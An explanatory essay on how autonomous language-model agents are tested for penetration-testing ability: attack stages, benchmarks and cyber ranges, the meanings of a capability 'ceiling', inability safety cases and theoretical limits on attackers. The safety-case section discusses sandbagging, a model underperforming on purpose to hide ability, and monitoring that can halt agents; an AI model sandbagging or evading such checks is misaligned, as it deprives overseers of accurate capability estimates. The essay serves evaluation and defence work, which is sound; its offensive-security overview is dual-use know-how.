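# Measuring the upper limits of language models in autonomous security testing, and what they mean for defence

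## What is being tested, and what "ceiling" can mean

In autonomous security testing, a software agent carries out an authorised attack on a computer system, choosing its own steps, to find out whether an intruder could break in. It automates penetration testing, which human specialists have long done by hand. *CHECK penetration testing*, a guidance page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines penetration testing as attempting to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Teaching slides from Dartmouth distinguish this from a vulnerability scan, which looks for published weaknesses and lists them, whereas a penetration tester goes on to exploit the weaknesses and gain access.

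The agent being tested is a language model (a program that generates text, including computer commands, from the text it receives) together with its harness, tools and budget. The harness is the software that passes instructions to the model, runs its commands and stores its notes. A test measures the whole agent, and the same model can score quite differently in another harness. Testers often speak of the "ceiling" of what such agents can do. The word has at least five meanings, and switching from one to another can reverse a conclusion.

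### The stages of a penetration test

Testers need permission before they start. In *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), a summary of the testing manual of the US standards institute NIST, Radack explains that they work under rules of engagement. These are detailed constraints set before the test, and they can rule out techniques likely to knock a service offline. An external test starts outside the organisation's defences, while an internal test starts behind them, often with the access of an ordinary user. Some tests are run without the IT staff's knowledge, and only these covert tests show how the staff respond to an attack.

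The attack itself begins with reconnaissance: the tester searches public records, then scans the network for machines that respond and the services they run. The tester then looks for a weakness in one of those services, such as outdated software or a guessable password, and exploits it to gain something the owner never meant to allow, usually a login or the ability to run commands. This first foothold usually comes with few rights, so the tester looks for a way to gain more, moving from ordinary user up to administrator. On a large network, the first machine rarely holds what the attacker wants, but passwords and keys stored on it may give access to the next. The tester moves from machine to machine (called lateral movement), repeating the earlier stages from each new position until the objective is within reach, such as a customer database or control of every account. The sequence from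 starting position to objective is called an attack path. The tester finishes the job by writing a report.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that each stage demands its own expertise as well as reasoning over everything the tester has found so far. Errors also add up across stages. An agent with an independent 90% chance of completing each of six stages would complete all six only 53% of the time.

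### One cycle of an agent at work

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024), a set of 33 practice targets for agents, breaks each cycle into an observation, a thought and an action. One of its simpler targets is a single machine on which a user has a weak password and can act as administrator.

The harness sends the model the objective, a record of the steps so far and the newest observation, which here is the scan's output showing one machine with a remote-login service. The model writes a thought (remote login is the only way in, so the password is worth testing) and an action, here a command for a password-guessing tool. The harness runs the command on the agent's workstation, a computer loaded with standard security tools. It then sends the tool's output, whether a working password or an error message, back to the model as the next observation, and the cycle repeats. The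 run ends when the model submits the contents of the secret file or the budget is used up.

Efficient solutions to the AutoPenBench targets take between 3 and 19 commands, though an agent on a large network may repeat the loop for many hours. The model interacts with the target only through the harness, so a harness that cuts off long outputs or loses notes can hide an ability the model has.

### Four kinds of test

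Capture-the-flag tasks are the least realistic kind and the easiest to mark. The agent connects to a vulnerable server and tries to find a hidden string, the flag. Its score is the share of flags it recovers. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a program can grade the answer by comparing two strings, and that the public competitions that supply many of the puzzles also provide a record of how people performed. But players post their solutions online. The targets are mostly Linux servers, and the few machines in a puzzle can usually all reach one another, which leaves little to explore. Good defensive monitoring is very rare.

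Reproductions of known vulnerabilities test agents on real weaknesses in real software instead of invented puzzles. Eleven of the 33 AutoPenBench targets are of this kind. Each runs a version of a product with a flaw that became public between 2014 and 2024, and an agent can reach the flag only by exploiting that flaw. The main score is again the share of flags captured, but Gioacchini and colleagues add partial credit for all 33 targets. They split each task into milestones and calculate a progress rate, which is the share of milestones reached. The weak-password target has eight milestones. An agent that logs in and notices the user's administrator rights, but never uses them, has reached five, so its progress rate is 0.625 and its success score is zero. Another language model checks the log for each milestone, and a person can correct its mistakes. He and colleagues found that success-or-failure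 scores without partial credit still dominate the field, and they argue that such scores cannot separate real skill from adaptation to one particular test.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. At AISI, experts build each range as a chain of hosts, services and weaknesses, starting where the attacker first has access to the network. Agents are scored on how far they get along the chain. One range in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has nine flags along the route. For The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company, AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens (word-pieces) the model has processed. A range can also check for an effect instead of a flag, such as whether the agent got stolen data out of the network. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for setting off alerts, so completing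 one is weak evidence that an agent could carry out an attack that somebody is trying to stop.

In the most realistic kind of test, the agent attacks current software in which nobody has planted anything. The tester sets a concrete security objective, and the agent scores if it achieves it by any route. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that evaluates the security risks of AI models, describes one such suite, FrontierCyber, which requires zero-days (flaws still unknown to the product's maker) in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard, and none in the top tier, Elite. It did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so either the tiers are small enough for chance to matter or human difficulty ratings only loosely match what is difficult for the agent.

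### From PentestGPT to whole intrusions

In an early systematic study, *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines, divided into 182 sub-tasks. The models could only write text, so a certified tester carried out each instruction as given, even when it was clearly wrong, and reported the outcome back. GPT-4 did best, completing 95 of the sub-tasks (52%) but only 5 of the 13 machines (four easy, one medium and neither of the two hard ones). The most common cause of failure was loss of context. The conversation outgrew the amount of text the models could take in at once, so they lost track of what earlier steps had found, and they kept working on whichever service had come up last. To address this, Deng and colleagues built a tool, also called PentestGPT, that kept a written tree of all the tasks and their status in one session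 and used separate sessions to word commands and condense tool output. It completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 did on its own.

Later agents ran their own commands, at first with little success. The autonomous agent in AutoPenBench solved 21% of the targets, while a version with a person helping solved 64%. Developers then built teams of cooperating agents and, as He and colleagues recount, trained models by trial and error on capture-the-flag tasks, where an automatic check supplies the reward. The best models' success rate on AISI's apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025, when AISI first saw a model complete an expert-level task. Models then began to complete whole simulated intrusions. In April 2026, AISI announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve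 Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved a better-protected range, with no planted route, in every completed run. That range had automated protection but, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes, no security staff to respond.

### Five meanings of "ceiling"

A hypothetical agent is tested on 50 targets, each with a planted weakness. It gets one attempt at each, with a plain harness and a budget of two million tokens, and it breaks into 35, a score of 70%. A hypothetical all-knowing observer could fill in the results of everything the testers did not try.

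| Meaning of "ceiling" | In the example | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the test's scale | 100% (50 of 50) | The scoring rule |
| Best score under fixed conditions | 70% (35 of 50) | The model, harness, budget and number of attempts |
| Best this model could do with full elicitation | 84% (42 of 50) | The model and the targets |
| Best any language model could do | 90% (45 of 50) | All models, including ones nobody has tested |
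| Best any attacker could do against these targets | 96% (48 of 50) | The targets; two are faulty and nobody can solve them |

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, harness, budget and repeated attempts. If the targets and the definition of success stay the same, each of the five figures (70%, 84%, 90%, 96% and 100%) must be at least as high as the one before it. The four steps hold, in order, because full elicitation includes the option of changing nothing, the best language model is at least as good as the one tested, an attacker can use any language model, and nobody can score above the maximum. The testers know only the 70%, which they measured, and the 100%, which they set as the maximum score.

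People most easily mistake a test's ceiling for the model's when the score is perfect. *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity*, from the security vendor MindFort, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 20 serious flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. If so, the model's limit is at or above the highest level the test can measure. AISI likewise presented its Zero Energy result as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

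A score below the maximum depends on the test conditions as well as the model, and the usual mistake is to read it as the model's limit. On The Last Ones, AISI found models still making progress at the largest budgets it tried, up to 100 million tokens, so a score at 10 million tokens reflects that budget as much as the model. AISI also raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points after two weeks of experiments with the prompts, tools and structure of its harness, and the improved harness needed only about 13% of the tokens to reach a 25% success rate. AISI concedes that it may underestimate the ceiling of capabilities in general, because it often cannot fine-tune the models (train them further for the task), does not use as much computing power per attempt as it could, and does not always build a special harness.

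Allowing repeated attempts is also part of elicitation, and an average success rate doesn't show how much they would help. If an agent had a 70% chance of solving each target on every attempt, then with three attempts per target it would solve 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, of them at least once. An agent that always solves the same 35 targets and never the other 15 would stay at 70% however often it tried. The invented agent, at 84%, is between these two, but its position can't be determined from one attempt per target.

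A ceiling for all language models needs a date, because new models keep being released. On CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's suites, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack from end to end, the average success rate was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol's result was less than half of Astra's, so it would have been a poor estimate of the limit for all models, and any amount of extra effort with Sol might not have shown this.

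The attacker's ceiling depends on the targets, and on some tests it is known in advance. If an author has planted a weakness in each target and checked that it works, every target has a solution and the ceiling is 100%. That check failed for the two faulty targets in the example. Current software with nothing planted may have no solution. Astra's zero on the Elite challenges could reflect the limits of the model, the conditions of the test, or systems that no attacker could have broken into under those rules, and the score would be the same in all three cases.

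## Deciding which limit a test could prove

A tester should decide which limit to claim before running anything, because testing cannot establish some of them. One genuine success proves that a model can break into a certain kind of network, but the tester needs to check it, since an agent can reach a flag through a leaked answer or a broken grader. Even a genuine success shows only that the attack is possible for the agent, which may fail at it most of the time. Proving that the model cannot break in would require ruling out every combination of prompts, harness, budget and luck, including those nobody has thought of, and a failed run rules out only one.

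Repeating a failed test gives only limited evidence that an agent cannot pass it. An agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts will fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). An attacker who makes 100 attempts with the same agent has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. After 20 independent failures, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 14%, and only for that agent under those conditions.

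### What an argument from failure needs

Failure on an easier task can still support a conclusion about the feared attack. If anyone able to carry out the attack must also be able to do the easier task, then an agent that cannot do the easier task cannot carry out the attack.

The smaller task must be necessary for the attack. If an intruder could log in with a stolen password, an agent's failure to find flaws in the login software is no evidence that the company is safe. The task should also be much easier than the full attack, so that an agent that fails the task is far from being able to carry out the attack. Astra's score of zero on the Elite challenges doesn't show that it would fail to break into an ordinary company, because doing so may be far easier than solving any of those challenges.

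The tester must also show that the agent cannot do the task, since failing it in a test does not prove this. That requires eliciting the agent's abilities at least as thoroughly as an attacker would. Finally, the argument needs a safety margin, because people will keep improving prompts and harnesses after the test.

### The inability safety case

Engineers in other industries already write down arguments of this kind, called safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

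In November 2024, AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). It sets out an "inability" argument that a language model could not cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks even with no safeguards. It breaks this claim into smaller ones, each specific enough for evidence to support, and lists "defeaters", the ways each could turn out to be false. The worked example concerns a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, who has several weeks and a budget of up to $1,000.

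| Premise | In the worked example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| The argument covers every dangerous kind of attack | A list of known attacks by attacker, method and target; monitoring for new kinds | Expert analysis of risks; plans for monitoring, revising the case and taking the model offline |
| Testing the easiest attacks is enough | Helping the non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure | Outside review of the choice |
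| The tasks represent the attack | Capture-the-flag tasks, one set for finding flaws and one for exploiting them | Experiments with people; expert judgement |
| The danger threshold is in the right place | The level of an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience | Scores of non-experts and apprentices working without the model |
| The tests match the ways attackers would use the model | Automated runs, automated runs with human help, and trials in which people use the model | Expert advice on the choice of set-ups |
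| The model scores below the threshold | The results on both sets of tasks | Independent review of the runs |
| The testers saw the model's best performance | Effort to match the attacker's; no deliberate underperformance by the model | Records of the elicitation; further training on the tasks |

The coverage premise depends least on testing. It divides all attacks into known and new kinds, but only the argument about known kinds relies on the model being unable to carry them out. For new kinds, the argument relies on the developer noticing them after release and withdrawing the model in time. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could happen faster than monitoring catches it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters.

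The template also leaves a gap among the known attacks, because it treats help as dangerous only when it raises an attacker to a higher tier of skill. A model that let an apprentice attack a thousand companies at once, with no more skill than before, would pass. Goemans and colleagues left such gains in volume to later research. They did the same with systems that attack without a human attacker, which they considered speculative in 2024. By 2026, agents were completing simulated intrusions by themselves, so a developer using the template today would have to add autonomous attacks.

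The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* justifies testing only the easiest attacks by arguing that a system incapable of those is very likely incapable of harder ones. This assumes that attacks which are easy for people are also easy for models. Astra solved more of the Hard challenges in FrontierCyber than of the Medium ones, which suggests that the order of difficulty is not always the same for models as for people. A developer would do better to test several kinds of simple attack than to trust one human ranking of difficulty.

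The choice of tasks is probably the weakest part of the argument. Goemans and colleagues accept a capture-the-flag set if its tasks resemble the necessary steps of the attack or if scores on it predict success at those steps. Only resemblance to a necessary step supports the strict argument from failure. A prediction rests on a correlation observed in earlier systems or in people, and a new model may not follow it. Developers who want to release a product also have a reason to pick tasks it does badly on, so the template calls for outsiders to check the selection.

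Setting the threshold requires knowing how real non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search, and hardly anyone had that data in 2024. Volunteers in a study may also be less determined than criminals. Goemans and colleagues admit that the lack of reliable human trials makes an inability case less credible. A non-expert who asks a chatbot for advice may get less out of the model than one who connects it to a ready-made harness, so a trial of the chatbot alone would miss the more dangerous use.

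The template requires testers to match the elicitation effort that the attacker in question could foreseeably make. For someone with $1,000, that effort is modest. To match a well-resourced state, which the template assumes would spend between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation, testers would need the best known methods: tools, a purpose-built harness, and fine-tuning. They would keep revising these on a separate set of practice tasks until the avoidable failures disappeared and further work brought little improvement. Even this may not be enough, because a state could train the model on a private collection of flaws that the testers have never seen. The inability argument is therefore much more convincing about amateurs than about states.

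A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. Their main check is fine-tuning. They reason that a model could not keep hiding an ability while being trained to use it, unless its capabilities jumped suddenly. The check can fail if the training examples demonstrate a method that doesn't suit the model.

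The template addresses several of these doubts by setting the danger threshold conservatively, but it gives no figure for the margin. AISI's two weeks of work on one harness added nearly 10 percentage points, which gives some idea of the scale. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of a task set and the agent solves 25%. One improvement of 10 points would leave the agent below the apprentices, and a second would take it past them. AISI accepts that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, since small errors in the tasks, the threshold or the elicitation could then reverse the conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a similar sketch and cautions that such a case might be neither sufficient nor sound, even for near-term systems.

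### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a Critical level of cyber capability. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out, a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems in the real world.
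- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise novel strategies for cyberattacks on hardened targets and execute them from start to finish.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold, the first model it has placed at this level. Because Astra might have seen the ExploitBench flaws in training, OpenAI built a test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in the same browser engine. During that test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorised from published reports. In separate assessments led by experts, it combined previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a web page. It also chained exploits on a hardened operating system to give an unprivileged user full control of the machine.

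All of this evidence concerns the zero-day condition. The announcement does not support the other condition, because it gives no example of Astra carrying out a novel attack strategy from start to finish. The detailed examples come from browsers and one operating system, so OpenAI is using its own judgement when it extends them to "many" critical systems. It also relies on judgement in concluding that Astra can do such work without human intervention, since it does not say how much guidance the experts gave.

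These doubts concern how far Astra exceeds the abilities of earlier models, and they do not revive the inability argument. Astra produced working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, so OpenAI cannot argue that it is too weak to cause severe harm without safeguards. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rests instead on those safeguards: restricted access to the advanced cyber functions, monitoring that can stop an agent in mid-task, and training to refuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these refusal rates do not measure what the models can do.

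The AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected this change. According to its *Safety cases at AISI*, capability tests were enough to rule out certain severe risks from the models of the time, such as irreversible loss of human control, because those models lacked the necessary abilities. The institute planned other arguments for stronger models. By June 2025, its *Safety Cases* listed a sketch based on controlling a capable model and an example based on safeguards against misuse. Developers can still argue that weaker models lack the necessary abilities, provided they update the argument as harnesses improve.

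### Rice's theorem

An inability case covers one model, but some results in computer science appear to limit every attacker, human or machine. The most general is Rice's theorem, which concerns questions about what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever reveals a password. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program.

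The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of programs that reveal the password. To learn whether a program P stops on some input, they could write a new program that simulates P on that input without displaying any output, then prints the password. The new program reveals the password if and only if P stops. The detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

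Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that undiscovered flaws in modern software are effectively unlimited. Turing's result assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but Spring replies that a program connected to a network can keep reading and writing indefinitely. He adds that even an isolated program using 3.5 gigabytes of memory has too many possible states for anyone to check, because the number of states is more than eight billion digits long.

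The theorem only rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program. A method can still be right about most of the programs that people write, or about one in particular, and answer "don't know" for the rest. For example, anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" does not reveal a password. An attacker's job is easier still, because they need to find only one flaw and never have to show that there are no others. They can notice that a line of code never checks the length of its input, even when the number of possible states makes it hard to prove that the program is safe.

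Rice's theorem bounds search methods, and only in the worst case. It puts no particular limit on a model or on a given target. No benchmark could detect the bound, because a benchmark contains a finite list of programs, and a procedure that looks up the answers in a table would get every one right.

### The number of flaws in a fixed target

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* contradicts Spring: "The defects are finite." Part of the disagreement is about counting. Spring starts from the states of a running program, and a single flaw may cover a vast number of them. Developers usually count two crashes as one flaw if a single fix removes both. Any one version of a program has a finite number of lines to fix, so by the developers' count its flaws must be finite, although the next version can bring new ones. This assumes that the owner has settled what the program may do, since a name server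 that answers queries from anyone on the internet may be a mistake in one company and a public service in another.

The number of vulnerabilities in a program can be finite and still be large and unknown. When Mozilla's engineers searched the Firefox browser with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, they found and fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs. They then used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 more vulnerabilities. The first count reflected the limits of the search that produced it, and the second may too. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, which gives a security vendor's view, also says the total is finite, but it argues that the industry is nowhere near finding every vulnerability because each better model can find flaws that earlier ones could not.

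Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same method could estimate the total number of flaws in a piece of software. If one search found 40 flaws, a second found 30, and 20 were in both, the estimate would be 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. But Spring points out that it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and that the two searches are not independent. If two models tend to look in the same places, the overlap might be 28, and the estimate for the same software would drop to about 43.

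The number of flaws is a limit set by the target, so it applies to anyone attacking that version, whatever model or method they use. A benchmark could detect this limit only if its author knew every flaw in advance, which is realistic for a small puzzle with planted weaknesses but not for a browser.

### Cryptographic hardness

Some cryptographic tasks appear to be out of reach for everyone. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 10⁷⁷, which Spring treats as a secure search space. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need around 10⁵⁹ seconds to try them all, and only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds have passed since the Big Bang. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have no shortcut, so confidence in them comes largely from the fact that skilled people have looked for one for a long time and failed.

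If that confidence is justified, the limit holds for every model and every search method, but it applies only to attacks that guess the key. An attacker could instead steal the key, and careless software can expose it. The Heartbleed flaw, which Spring gives as an example of badly managed memory, let outsiders read parts of a server's memory that should have been private.

A benchmark could not detect this limit, because agents would score zero both on a task that required breaking a sound cipher and on one that was merely too difficult for current models. The cipher task is still useful as a control. If an agent appears to solve it, the tester should check for a leaked key or a broken grader before announcing a breakthrough.

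### Formal verification

Software engineers can sometimes prove that a program has no flaws of a given kind. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). *seL4*, the original account of its verification, describes a machine-checked proof that the C code does what an abstract specification requires. The seL4 project notes that its proofs also exclude classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method that works on all programs, because the developers only proved something about one program.

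Every such proof has assumptions, and an attacker can look for one that is false. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were all correct. As seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output on supported processors, but handwritten assembly, boot code and cache handling may still contain faults. The guarantees also vary by platform and configuration.

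The information-flow proofs do not cover timing channels, in which an attacker works out a secret from how long operations take. Sison (2026) describes work to extend the proofs to these channels, but cites earlier tests in which some could not be closed because the Intel-type and Arm processors tested lacked the necessary instructions. The design may also be wrong, and Spring warns that a faithful implementation of a bad design will still have vulnerabilities.

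Formal verification limits what any attacker can do to the target, provided the proof's assumptions hold. A benchmark could not establish that limit. If a thousand agents failed to find a buffer overflow in the verified code, their failure would add almost nothing to the proof. A single successful attack would be far more informative, because it would show that an assumption was false or that the attack lay outside what the proof covers.

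### The cost of finding the next flaw

Even where flaws remain, looking for them may become too expensive. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how many machines it takes to find more flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. They tested almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzing tools, LibFuzzer and AFL, using more than four years of processor time. Finding the same flaws in half the time took twice as many machines, but finding more flaws in the same time meant multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor for each additional flaw. They imagine a company that finds five new critical bugs by running its fuzzers on 100 times as many machines. Once the company has fixed those bugs, an attacker would need another hundredfold increase in machines to find at most five more.

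The explanation is that some flaws are far rarer than others. If a random input triggers flaw *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of flaws found after *n* inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the flaws. A flaw will probably turn up once *n* reaches about 1/*pᵢ*. If the probabilities are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 4,000 and so on, each doubling of the number of inputs brings roughly one more flaw within reach. The pattern breaks down if only one flaw is left or if all flaws are equally likely. The formula also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed. Fuzzers such as LibFuzzer and AFL learn from earlier inputs, so for them the law rests on observation instead.

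Böhme and Falk estimated the results for thousands of machines from test runs lasting from hours to three months, treating twice the time as twice the machines. They ignored the overhead of coordinating the machines, which would increase the number needed to find each extra flaw. Their data also include exceptions. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the program in 45 minutes than eight did. On the file-reading library LibXML2, coverage unexpectedly began to rise faster as they added machines, and three months of further testing showed two phases of steady growth.

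The law covers only one search method, running the same fuzzer on more machines. It describes how much computing the search takes and sets no final stopping point. Practitioners who discussed the result with Böhme and Falk pointed out that a better fuzzer, for example one that generates inputs in a format the program accepts, can cut the computing needed to find a given flaw by orders of magnitude. A model that finds flaws by reading the source code also changes the chance of finding a given flaw. Mozilla had used fuzzing on Firefox before its engineers turned to Mythos Preview, and some of the browser's code had always been hard to fuzz.

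A benchmark can detect this limit. The tester multiplies the budget by the same factor several times and checks whether each increase adds about the same number of successes. The result would show how much budget that agent needs for its search, but not how many flaws remain or how much budget another agent would need. Agents also may not follow the same law as fuzzers, because an agent can reason about a failed attempt and try something different.

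### Reading a limit from repeated failure

Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably argue that failures reveal limits. Suppose that an agent's score stays flat while its budget rises tenfold, that several teams rebuild the harness without improving the score, and that models from different developers all fail at the same step. These results make it less likely that the cause is too little computing power, poor tools or a quirk of one model, so a limit common to all the models becomes the most plausible explanation left. People reason the same way when they trust a cipher because nobody has broken it. Organisations planning their defences also cannot wait for proof that models are unable to do something, because that proof may never come.

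The argument is weaker for language models than for ciphers. Cryptographers have attacked the same fixed ciphers for many years with very different methods. Language models learn from similar text, often have similar designs, and may run in similar harnesses, so five models failing in the same way can provide little more evidence than one failure. A faulty target would also make them all fail in the same way. The failures can also disappear quickly. Deng and colleagues saw three models lose track of earlier findings, then reduced the problem in the same study by changing the harness. A flat curve can also start rising again, as the faster growth on LibXML2 shows.

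Mozilla's experience is a larger example. For years, elite researchers had reasoned through source code to find bugs that fuzzers missed. Mozilla's engineers write that computers "were completely incapable of doing this a few months ago", and now consider Mythos Preview as capable as the best researchers. Mozilla was working in partnership with the model's developer, but the 271 fixes are substantial evidence. The same caution applies to Mozilla's forecast that future models will not discover entirely new forms of vulnerability. Mozilla bases this partly on not having seen any so far. Its better reason is that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could understand it.

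Repeated failure supports a narrower claim, that agents of this kind, given this much effort at this date, usually stop at this point. That is good evidence of how the same agents would perform next week, but poor evidence of what a new model or a determined state could do. The result is more useful if the tester also finds out what stopped the agents. If a human expert can solve the task under the same rules, the target itself is not the obstacle. If the agent finishes the attack after a single hint, it was stuck on the step that the hint supplied. Goemans and colleagues recommend varying the amount of human help to find the least that a model needs to succeed, which also gives an early indication of how small an improvement would overturn the result.

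## Choosing targets that the best model cannot exhaust

Testers can find an agent's limit only if some targets are too hard for it. Targets that every agent solves, or that none solves, do not separate the agents' scores. The most useful targets for comparing strong models are those that the best model solves in only some attempts. A test also needs easier targets for weaker models and harder targets for future models.

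### Public and private tasks

Public tasks are cheap, and outsiders can repeat the test. Ghanem also values the human results in Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from four competitions, with the time the first team took to solve each one. The main drawback is contamination, because a model that has seen a solution in its training data may succeed more through recall than skill. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. These figures already include a downward correction for contamination in some older models.

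*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, then tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. Lee and Brumley published the targets and full transcripts of the runs by publicly available models, so a developer could accidentally train a new model on them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score drops from 100% on ExploitBench to 39.0% on flaws from June to August 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol's drops from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination could explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit, and some may not permit a full attack at all. Human experts could help separate these explanations by attacking a sample from each set. It is also unclear whether Astra's perfect score covers all 41 published flaws, since MindFort describes ExploitBench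 as a set of 20.

Private tasks reduce the risk of contamination. For CyScenarioBench, Irregular's analysts study real incidents, identify the decisions and constraints the attackers faced, and build new environments around them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the method, but the company doesn't release the scenarios, so outsiders cannot check them for errors and no competition supplies human results. AISI also commissions its own puzzles, and Ghanem explains that it must recruit people to solve them if it wants a human baseline.

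### Planted flaws and unaltered products

Planted flaws give the tester a known maximum score and a rough idea of difficulty. An unaltered product provides neither, but an agent working on it may show a skill that no test designer would have thought to test.

Tests built from published flaws can also have an unknown maximum score. *ExploitGym* contains 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and they were not selected for whether they permit a complete attack. The ExploitGym team privately estimated that 60–70% do, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If that estimate is right and OpenAI ran the test in its default setting, Astra's score of 42.4% would be between 61% and 71% of the maximum. Epoch AI also found that about 5% of the 1,507 past flaws in CyberGym are described too vaguely to identify,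 so a model could exhaust that test at about 95%.

Keeping a working solution for every task removes this uncertainty, but testers who want unaltered products have to accept it.

### Short puzzles and long chains

A short puzzle isolates one skill, and a tester can run many of them. Irregular reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. A longer chain of tasks can reveal these failures and separate agents that look equally good on single steps. If a chain has 32 independent steps, an agent with a 96.3% chance of completing each step finishes the chain 30% of the time, while one with a 98.4% chance finishes it 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and depend on each other, so these figures only illustrate how small differences compound.

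Building a good chain takes more work than linking puzzles together. Ghanem gives the example of a document on one machine that describes another part of the network. Tools that generate ranges automatically tend to lose such clues because they assemble each range from separate parts. Ghanem also wants false leads, which puzzles seldom contain, so that the agent has to explore and sometimes turn back. AISI drew on outside specialists for this work, and *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the security firm SpecterOps, includes AISI's thanks to the firm for designing and building ranges.

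Long chains cost more to run, so testers usually run fewer of them. An agent that gets stuck at an early step also never reaches the later ones, so the tester learns nothing about its ability to complete them.

### A pass mark or scored steps

ExploitBench shows how much detail a single pass mark can leave out. Lee and Brumley divide an attack into 16 capabilities in five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers cover reaching the faulty code; triggering the flaw, for example by crashing the program; gaining controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox (a barrier meant to contain a successful attack); gaining access to memory outside it; and controlling the program and being able to run any command.

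In the standard set-up, none of the eight publicly available models could run arbitrary commands through any of the 41 flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then available only to selected partners, did so through 18. A test that counted only running commands would have given all eight public models zero, but the steps show that they routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. They rarely built the memory access needed to escape the sandbox, and of the eight, only GPT-5.5 escaped it, on one flaw. When models received occasional hints, GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 of the 16 capabilities and Mythos Preview 9.90, as reported in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

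Testers should report the rate of complete successes alongside the average number of steps, because an average of eight steps does not mean that the agent can carry out half an attack. The lowest tier mostly requires reading the patch, and Lee and Brumley count it as a floor.

Scoring steps is harder when the agent can choose its own route, because test designers cannot list the steps in advance. Irregular therefore places markers in the target. On one phone, for example, its engineers installed an app with a unique name that a web browser cannot legitimately access. If the name appears in the agent's reasoning during a browser attack, the agent has probably obtained information it should not have, even if it never completes the objective.

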